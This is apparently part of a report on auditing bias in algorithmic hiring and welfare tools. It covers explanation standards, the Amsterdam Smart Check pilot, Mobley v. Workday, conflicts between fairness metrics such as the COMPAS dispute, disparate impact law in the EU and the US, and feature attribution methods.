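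| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Whatever meets the stated objective | Developers, users, regulators, people affected | Partly. An auditor can check that the method suits the objective, but there is no pass mark. |
| NIST's four principles | Reasons for an output, and the system's limits | Anyone who receives the output or oversees the system | Partly. Researchers can test whether readers understand an explanation. Testing whether it is accurate is much harder. |
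| ICO and Turing guidance | Reasons, responsibility, data, fairness, performance and impact | Mainly the person affected, but also staff and auditors | Largely. An auditor can compare most statements with the organisation's records. |

All three are voluntary. The UK guidance helps organisations meet data protection law but is not a statutory code, and an employer in Paris or Berlin that follows it does so by choice.

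### The UK guidance applied to a rejected applicant

Suppose a logistics company rejects a woman who applied to be a shift planner. A tool scored her application form and a timed scheduling exercise, and a recruiter followed its recommendation. Under each of the guidance's six headings, the company could write something like this:

| Type of explanation | What the company could tell her |
|---|---|
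| Rationale | "You scored 44 and we interviewed people who scored 50 or more. The scheduling exercise lowered your score most. Your six years of experience raised it." |
| Responsibility | "Our recruitment manager made the decision and can review it. Her contact details are below." |
| Data | "We used your form and your exercise results. We did not use your photo or anything from social media." |
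| Fairness | "Over the past year the tool recommended 46% of the men who applied for planning jobs and 41% of the women. We check these figures every three months." |
| Safety and performance | "The tool is less reliable for people who do the exercise on a phone. If you did, you may repeat it on a computer." |
| Impact | "This score counts for this vacancy only. We will not use it if you apply again." |

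From the line on fairness, she learns how the tool treats women as a group, which she could not demand to know under the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act. Here the impact ratio is about 0.89. If she suspects that the timed exercise caused the gap, she can start from that figure. An employer worried about being sued might well leave the line out, and can do so because the guidance is voluntary.

An auditor could verify most of the letter in an afternoon. The score should be in the logs, the selection rates in the monitoring reports and the manager's power to overturn decisions in her job description. The statement that the exercise lowered the score most is harder to verify, because the auditor would have to establish whether the explanation method reflects what the model did.

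### Who writes the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, objects to how these standards are made. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It relies on two CJEU rulings. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. If standards are law, the group argues, the public should also be able to see who writes them. It wants the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. It also claims that a few large companies dominate the work.

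The last claim is hard to check, which somewhat supports the complaint. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies. Their online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person, and the Commission has no official figures either. It cites a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC's newsletter reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and cautions that they may not be representative. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to draft text and defend it through years of meetings.

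The Commission answers that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It says that publishing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejects holding the committee to the strict conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that build AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a fair reason not to bar those companies, but a weaker reason not to name them.

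The standards bodies can cite several ways for outsiders to take part. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards body during the public enquiry. A task group on inclusiveness, chaired by ETUC, has met since 2023, and the standards bodies also have an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

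In slides for a CEN-CENELEC event in January 2026, however, ETUC described its right to give an opinion on standards as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". Only the national bodies can vote, and ETUC does not have 34 experts to send to them. ETUC also said that only professional standardisers can afford to participate. The EU contributes to the cost, but ETUC's share averages €366,000 a year for its work on all standards.

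The public enquiry on EN 18286 is the best evidence that outside comment can matter. It drew 1,288 comments, and the draft failed to win enough support from the national members, so the committee had to revise it before a further vote. Later drafts may get less scrutiny. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures from October 2025, under which a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry result on a draft is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. They could therefore publish the bias standard with a flaw that a civil society group had already pointed out.

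The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, praised the Commission's cooperation but found important issues remained, especially public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the European Commission's (2026) reply. That finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit.

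Davis and Schmidt raise a problem that published minutes would not solve. Deciding how much bias to tolerate is a political choice, and in their view the AI Act gives it to people whose expertise is mainly technical. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to make the choice itself, but if it waits for everyone to agree, it may never decide. They admit that criticising this arrangement is easier than replacing it. The risk management draft avoids the problem by letting each provider decide what is acceptable, although providers have the most to gain from a lenient answer.

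## The view that outsiders should do the auditing

Many academic auditors, civil liberties groups and investigative journalists don't trust providers to judge their own systems. They argue that an unfair system can pass an audit if the company chooses the auditor, the data and the metric.

A vendor that hires its own auditor can publish a misleading report in which everything is true. Suppose the vendor suspects that its screening tool rejects too many women for engineering jobs. It can have the auditor test all jobs together, so that good results for women in sales offset the gap, or ask for a metric on which the tool does well. If the auditor still finds a problem, the vendor can keep that report to itself and hire someone else.

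The choice of metric can change which group a model appears to disadvantage, as happened with a welfare model that Amsterdam built and later dropped. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated several metrics for the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Among applicants whose files did not warrant an investigation, the model flagged 44% of non-Dutch people and 26% of Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong for 40% of Dutch people and 33% of non-Dutch people. A city that wanted to look fair to migrants could have published only the second comparison.

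Some organisations never check their own models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### Who pays for an audit and who sees the result

| | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
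| Internal audit | The organisation | Its managers or lawyers | The organisation, and any authority that can demand it |
| Paid external audit | The organisation | The organisation, unless a law sets the question | The organisation, which usually decides whether to publish |
| Scrutiny by a regulator | Usually taxpayers | The regulator, within its legal powers | The regulator, and the public if it publishes |
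| Scrutiny by researchers or journalists | Universities, foundations, donors or readers | The researchers or journalists | Anyone, once they publish |

Internal auditors have full access and can fix a fault before it harms anyone, but they work for the people whose product they are criticising. External auditors are more independent, though they still depend on the client for their fee and perhaps for future contracts. New York's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor but lets the company being audited pay for one, and pymetrics funded the study that confirmed its safeguards. Paying for an audit gives the company a say in what the auditor examines, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

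Journalists and academics have their own incentives. They tend to audit systems they already suspect, so their findings are a poor guide to how common bias is.

### What each level of access reveals

Suppose a women's group suspects that a CV-screening tool marks down applicants for career breaks and therefore rejects more women. How much of this the group can prove depends on the information it can access.

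From a published summary, the group might learn that the impact ratio for women is 0.84. That suggests a problem but not its cause.

If the group can submit applications and see the outputs, it can run paired tests with CVs that differ only in a two-year break. This is the first level of access at which it could detect the penalty. If the CV with the break scores eight points lower every time, the group knows that the tool penalises breaks. It still doesn't know how many real applicants have breaks, or how often losing eight points changes an interview to a rejection.

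The group could count the women affected if it had records of real decisions that included each applicant's sex and career history. Ferrara describes a test for auditors who have the inputs, data on group membership and the final ranking but cannot open the model. The test checks whether an applicant's rank still depends on group membership after the auditor has accounted for relevant qualifications. It would miss this bias if the auditor counted an unbroken career as a qualification.

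If the group had the model itself, it could change one input at a time and measure exactly how much a break counts against different applicants. Journalists did something similar in Rotterdam, where officials used risk scores to pick about 1,000 benefit recipients a year for investigation (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The journalists ran realistic profiles through the model (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). A non-Dutch mother struggling financially had one of the highest risk scores, and her score was higher still if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

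Access to the model can also expose bias that equal pass rates hide. The tool might lower women's scores for career breaks but raise them for some other input, so that men and women pass at the same rate while women who took breaks are still at a disadvantage. Ferrara proposes calculating how much each input contributed to each score, then training a second model to predict the applicant's sex from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the tool is treating men and women differently.

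The group can learn why the penalty exists only from documents and staff. The vendor may have chosen it deliberately, or an engineer may have warned about it and got no reply. Recruiters could also tell the group whether they ever overrule a low score.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave outsiders unusually good access. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked the city for code, data and documents on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, and the city immediately complied. Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported this in June 2025 in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

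In Amsterdam, caseworkers check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

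The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model that is fairly easy to understand. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

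The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging an equal share of each group. In May 2022 it tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

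To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose files had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. The nationality gap almost disappeared, and the model seemed better than caseworkers at picking out files that needed a closer look.

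The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. Smart Check flagged more people than before and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, so the original bias had reversed.

Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

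Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, though it had found them biased too, and by mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on their bias.

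The city found the main faults itself and ended the pilot a year and a half before the journalists published. The outsiders asked a question the city had not, and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents and that correcting for nationality had widened this gap. They also showed the public how a project could follow most of the usual advice on responsible AI and still fail.

This access was still limited because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. City staff instead ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some figures differed from those in its published bias report. Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering, but it had to trust the totals. The case is good evidence for openness but weaker evidence that organisations cannot audit themselves.

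### Suing for the evidence: Mobley v. Workday

When a company won't open its files, a lawsuit may force it to. US courts can order each side to hand over relevant evidence, a process called discovery. The best-known attempt to use discovery against an AI hiring vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for Northern California.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and got none of them. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). He and the applicants who later joined him claim that the tools have a disparate impact by race, age and disability, and this year they added a claim about sex. One of the tools compares an applicant's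 skills with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers decide whom to reject.

Workday was not the applicants' prospective employer, so the court first had to decide whether they could sue it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let them proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than mechanically applying employers' criteria. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, notes that this liability covers what Workday's AI does but not screening on criteria that an employer sets.

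In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, although many of the applicants lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* say she accepted that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. In July she refused Workday an early appeal against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

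The age claim is also a collective action, which people must choose to join. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin found that the court can decide collectively whether the system disadvantages people over 40. The standard at that stage is low, close to requiring only that the allegations be plausible, and the order only allowed the applicants to notify others. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

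The applicants have had less success getting evidence about bias. In a 2025 discovery dispute before the same court (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025), Workday said it had no group-membership data for the records it had used to check its models for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated that data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because Workday's contracts say that the customers own it, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Workday did have to hand over the historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS. Even so, the privilege ruling gives other companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers.

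In September 2026 the applicants asked the court to let them sue as a class, which would cover people who had not signed up individually. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. It points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contain no ages.

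The missing ages weaken the applicants' case, but they don't show that the tools treat older people fairly. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### The case against outside audits

Vendors object that outsiders could expose trade secrets. A competitor could copy a leaked model, and applicants could learn to game it. Contracts can also require secrecy. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the IT company NNIT cited confidentiality when it declined to discuss its contracts with Amnesty International, which was investigating Danish welfare algorithms. These are good reasons to impose conditions on access, such as confidentiality agreements, but weak reasons to refuse it altogether, since researchers can send test CVs to a hiring tool without seeing its code.

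Privacy is a more serious objection, because the people at risk are the applicants. Someone who sends an employer her CV and details of a disability has not agreed to let a newspaper read them. Removing her name may not protect her if her career history identifies her.

Outside audits also take time. Lighthouse spent eight months testing Smart Check, and city staff had to run much of the analysis. A large vendor could spare the staff and time, but a small employer facing several such requests might not be able to.

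It is also hard to know which auditors to trust. A good auditor of hiring tools needs to understand statistics, discrimination law and how recruiters behave, and few people know all three. AI auditors have no generally accepted licence or agreed professional standard. Two competent auditors could test the same tool on different data, use different metrics and reach opposite conclusions. Making outside audits compulsory before fixing these problems could mainly create business for firms that sell quick approvals.

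### Accreditation, registers and research access

One proposed remedy is to accredit auditors. A public body would test their competence, stop them from selling advice to companies they audit, and withdraw accreditation for poor work. The EU AI Act already has similar rules for notified bodies, the outside assessors it requires for some high-risk systems, but most recruitment and credit tools never go to one. Accreditation would improve auditors' competence more than their independence as long as the companies they audit still chose and paid them. A regulator could address this by assigning auditors and charging vendors a levy to cover the fees.

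An audit register would make it harder to hide a bad result. Companies would have to record each audit when they commissioned it, including the question and the metric, and add the findings later. If a vendor dropped an auditor halfway through, anyone could see the unfinished entry. Existing registers are more limited. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, Amsterdam described Smart Check's purpose, its 15 data points and the pilot, so residents could learn about the system while the city was still testing it.

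Researchers also need access to data, and legal protection, because sending fictitious applications may break a website's terms of use. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks, but it does not cover an ordinary employer's hiring records. Lighthouse Reports suggests that its arrangement with Amsterdam, in which the city kept the records and released only totals, could be a template for auditing public bodies. A regulator could run the researchers' code on the records so that the audit does not rely on the organisation's word.

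## Which differences between groups count as unfair

Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, but when it flagged someone, the flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. Measures of fairness can conflict like this in almost any scoring system, so an auditor who calls a tool fair has to say which measure they used.

### Why the measures conflict

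The hiring tool from the earlier example selected 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 164 of 400 from group B. Suppose that 300 applicants in group A and 140 in group B are qualified for the job. The share of qualified applicants, called the base rate, is then 50% in group A and 35% in group B. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

The error rates are equal, so a qualified applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group. But 240 of the 300 people selected from group A are qualified (80%), compared with 112 of the 164 from group B (68%). Group B has more unqualified applicants for each qualified one, so the same error rates make unqualified people a larger share of those selected. The selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 41% for group B.

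The vendor could try to fix one of these gaps by moving the cut-off for group B. Separate cut-offs are illegal in US employment tests, but they make the trade-off easy to see.

| | Group A | Group B now | Group B, higher cut-off | Group B, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 240 of 300 (80%) | 112 of 140 (80%) | 92 of 140 (66%) | 126 of 140 (90%) |
| Unqualified people selected | 60 of 300 (20%) | 52 of 260 (20%) | 23 of 260 (9%) | 74 of 260 (28%) |
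| Qualified share of those selected | 80% | 68% | 80% | 63% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 41% | 29% | 50% |

The higher cut-off gives both groups the same precision (the share of selected people who are qualified), but it makes the tool reject a third of group B's qualified people. The lower cut-off equalises selection rates, but under it a qualified person from group A is less likely to be selected than one from group B.

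Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no adjustment gets round this. The proof rests on one equation, in which p is the base rate:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never selects an unqualified person, because both false positive rates are then zero.

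*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. It sets three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group so that, for example, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group turn out to be qualified. The average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups, and the average score of unqualified people should also be the same in both. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, and they can nearly hold only when the data are close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software.

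Equal selection rates conflict with the other measures too. When base rates differ, a yes-or-no tool can have equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it no better than choosing at random. Grazioso and colleagues show that a system that sorts people into three or more classes, as some pymetrics clients did with coloured bands, can have both under very specific conditions.

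These results rule out exact equality, but the unavoidable gap may be small. If 190 people in group B were qualified instead of 140, the same error rates would give a precision of 78%, close to group A's 80%. A vendor that attributes a large gap to this mathematical limit should therefore have to show how much the base rates differ.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, Northpointe's software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. It reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica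 concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe answered with a different measure, the reoffending rate among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk. That rate was about the same for Black and white defendants.

Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the two groups' error rates had to differ at any cut-off where precision was equal. Some critics thought ProPublica's high-risk cut-off of 4 was too low, but a large gap in error rates remained at 7.

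Northpointe's measure does not show which group is harmed more by wrong ratings. Suppose judges add 12 months to the sentence of anyone rated high-risk and, among defendants who would not reoffend, the tool gives that rating to 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. These Black defendants then serve 2.4 months longer on average than the white defendants, although they are no more dangerous. ProPublica's measure cannot distinguish a fault in the tool from a difference in base rates.

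Both measures also depend on how researchers count reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which is not the same as future crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and neither side's calculation can correct for this.

### What each idea of fairness assumes

The same problem arises in hiring, because somebody has to decide who counts as qualified. Each of the main ideas of fairness depends on that decision in a different way.

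**Equal selection** means selecting the same share of applicants from each group. It doesn't require measuring qualifications, which is an advantage for people who distrust the measure or think past disadvantage explains why one group scores lower. Chouldechova considers equal selection well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to defend for predicting crime. It makes little sense in medicine because, as Grazioso and colleagues point out, a disease may be more common in one sex. It also ignores which members of each group are selected, so an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully from group A and at random from group B.

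Supporters of **equal error rates** think a qualified person should have the same chance of selection in either group. This appeals to applicants, but it assumes that the record of who is qualified is right. Suppose managers underrate group B, and 40 of its 260 "unqualified" applicants could do the job well. If the tool selects 20% of those 40, the same rate as for the other "unqualified" applicants, it selects a total of 120 of group B's 180 capable people, or 67%, compared with 80% in group A. The audit would show equal error rates and miss this gap.

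**Equal meaning of a score** matters most to the person using the score. If a 0.7 signals a stronger candidate in one group than in another, a recruiter who notices has a reason to treat the groups differently. Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration "clearly crucial" for a risk tool. But a score can be perfectly calibrated to biased managers' ratings, in which case it predicts whom those managers will like. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If the groups have equal base rates, a tool that gives every applicant that rate as a score meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' fairness conditions but doesn't help the employer choose between applicants.

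Under **equal treatment of individuals**, similar people should get similar decisions, whatever the totals for each group. Cynthia Dwork and others defined this formally, but their definition needs a measure of how similar two applicants are, and Grazioso and colleagues note that it doesn't supply one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had likewise thought the rule of treating like cases alike was empty until someone decides which likenesses matter. If two applicants differ only in a two-year career break, an employer who thinks breaks matter will consider them different, but a woman who took one to raise a child will not. Equal treatment therefore assumes that the employer has already chosen fair criteria.

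Selection rates are the best first measure for hiring because they don't depend on the employer's own view of who is qualified. They aren't enough on their own, because the same gap between groups can appear whether a tool overlooks capable people or reflects a real difference in skills.

### How European courts judge a gap

EU law on indirect discrimination has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A rule that puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" must have a legitimate aim and be an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The directives on race, on sex, and on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work all use this test. An applicant from group B could present the selection rates of 50% and 41%, and a court would decide whether that gap amounts to a particular disadvantage. If it did, the employer would have to justify using the tool, which would be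 hard if another tool did the job as well with a smaller gap.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that software cannot fully decide which differences between groups are unfair. European courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap must be to count and which evidence to accept. They often rely more on common sense than on statistics. A programmer who wrote a fixed threshold into an audit tool would settle questions that the law leaves to judges.

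They still want courts and companies to have consistent figures to argue over, and for this they propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. The auditor compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones. If the first is larger, the group has come off worse. The auditor then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as being qualified:

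| | Group B's share of those rejected | Group B's share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 44% (236 of 536) | 35% (164 of 464) |
| Qualified applicants | 32% (28 of 88) | 32% (112 of 352) |
| Unqualified applicants | 46% (208 of 448) | 46% (52 of 112) |

The disparity across all applicants is about nine percentage points, and it disappears once the auditor separates qualified from unqualified people. The employer would rely on the second and third rows. The applicant would reply that the employer's test of who is qualified is itself unfair, which would make the first row relevant again. As its designers intended, the measure shows the court exactly what the two sides disagree about but doesn't settle who is right.

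### The American argument over unequal results

American law on unequal results goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers and had no significant link to job performance. The Supreme Court held that they violated Title VII even without intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle into the statute in 1991.

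In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told federal agencies to give cases involving it low priority. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment because it requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes.

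*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gives the fullest version of this argument. Title VII forbids discrimination "because of" a trait, which the office reads as a ban on unequal treatment and not on unequal results. The office adds that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so almost any employer could face a claim.

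Their main example of the pressure this puts on employers is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, held a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim, and the firefighters who had passed sued and won.

In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of campaign groups, answers the order by arguing that disparate impact doctrine has never treated every difference as unlawful, since an employer can justify even a substantial gap. In its view, removing a barrier that serves no real purpose is not racial balancing, and Title VII expressly bans quotas. It also notes that the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing in 2015, six years after *Ricci*, despite arguments in several outside briefs that such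 claims were unconstitutional.

*Ricci* partly supports both sides. The city acted out of fear of being sued, which is the pressure the Justice Department describes. But it lost because it had never properly checked whether the exam was job-related, and so had no strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. An employer that throws out results just to even up the numbers therefore already risks breaking the law. The critics have the better reading of current law. That could change, because the Office of Legal Counsel draws on two voting-rights rulings from 2026 in which the Supreme Court took a stricter view of decisions based on race.

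The opinion would leave disparate impact claims possible but hard to win. An employer would only need to show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and tests would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. The tool in the example, which selects four-fifths of qualified people and one-fifth of unqualified ones, would pass easily.

### What remains in force in December 2026

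Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact principle. *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* (Allen and Timko) reports that the EEOC decided to drop investigations based only on disparate impact from 30 September 2025. That December, the Justice Department removed the principle from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). This month's EEOC vote against the Uniform Guidelines also removed the main federal guidance on how to measure a gap in hiring.

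Several states have moved the other way. Allen and Timko, whose consultancy advises employers on such testing, describe new rules in four of them. *States are Passing Their Own Disparate Impact Laws*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, adds the broader Illinois law of July 2026.

| State | In force from | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 | Employers must justify practices that have an adverse impact. They can cite their own bias testing in their defence. |
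| New York | 19 December 2025 | A discriminatory effect can be enough, whatever the motive. |
| New Jersey | 1 January 2026 | Employers need empirical evidence for the practice. An applicant can win by pointing to a fairer alternative even if it works less well. |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 for AI; 1 January 2027 for all hiring criteria | Employers may not use AI, or from 2027 any method, that has the effect of discriminating. |

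California and New Jersey have also adopted the Uniform Guidelines into their own rules, so the four-fifths rule probably survives there after its federal repeal. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, from January 2027 Colorado replaces the risk programmes and yearly impact assessments in its original AI Act with a duty to give notice and disclose information. The state's general ban on disparate impact remains.

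The federal government may challenge some of these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state regulation of AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights thinks the government's legal case is weak.

An employer that operates in several places can therefore get different answers about the same tool. In the earlier example, removing the timed puzzle raised the impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.93, but the new version might predict performance slightly less well. If so, the employer could keep the puzzle under the Justice Department's opinion, because the alternative isn't equally effective. In New Jersey, a rejected applicant could win by pointing to that alternative. A European court would ask whether the small gain in accuracy makes the puzzle necessary.

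### What an auditor can report

An auditor can't reconcile the measures, but she can state which one she used, why it fits the decision and which others the tool fails. The right measure depends largely on what happens to the people the system picks out. When a benefits office uses scores to choose whom to investigate, the people it wrongly flags are harmed, so the false positive rate matters most. Some American probation services use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, so a high score may benefit a person, and the people harmed are those the tool misses.

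For the hiring tool, the auditor might write:

"We compared the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, because the employer uses the tool to reject people. That share is 80% in both groups. Two other measures show a gap. Group B's impact ratio is 0.82, and the difference in selection rates is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the people selected, 68% from group B are qualified, compared with 80% from group A. 'Qualified' means a rating of at least 4 out of 5 from a manager after one year. We estimated this rating for applicants who were not hired, and we have not tested whether managers rate the two groups fairly."

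A vendor would prefer to publish only the first two sentences. The last one is the most useful for challenging the result, because the equal 80% would be wrong if managers had overlooked 40 capable people in group B.

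## Whether computed explanations show how a model decided

When an employer tells an applicant that a timed exercise lowered her score most, that explanation usually comes from a different program than the one that scored her. If the scoring model adds up hundreds of decision trees, nobody can tell by inspecting it why it gave a particular score, so the organisation runs software that feeds the model altered inputs and infers from the outputs which inputs mattered. The accuracy of the reasons in a rejection letter depends on that inference.

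### Three explanations of one rejection

Suppose an employer scores applicants with this formula and interviews anyone who reaches 0.40:

score = 0.50 + 0.04 × (years of experience − 5) + 0.20 × (certificate − 0.5)

The certificate counts as 1 for people who hold it and 0 for people who don't. The average applicant has five years' experience and half of applicants hold the certificate, so the average score is 0.50. An applicant with two years' experience and no certificate scores 0.28, and the employer rejects her.

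**Feature attribution** assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to a score. In a simple formula like this, the contribution is the input's weight times the difference between her value and the average. Experience contributes 0.04 × (2 − 5) = −0.12, and the certificate contributes 0.20 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.10. Together they account for the full 0.22 difference between her score and the average. Barach uses the same kind of sum to break down the results of his per-decision audits.

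Most models are not simple sums, because the effect of one input can depend on another. SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, handles this with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

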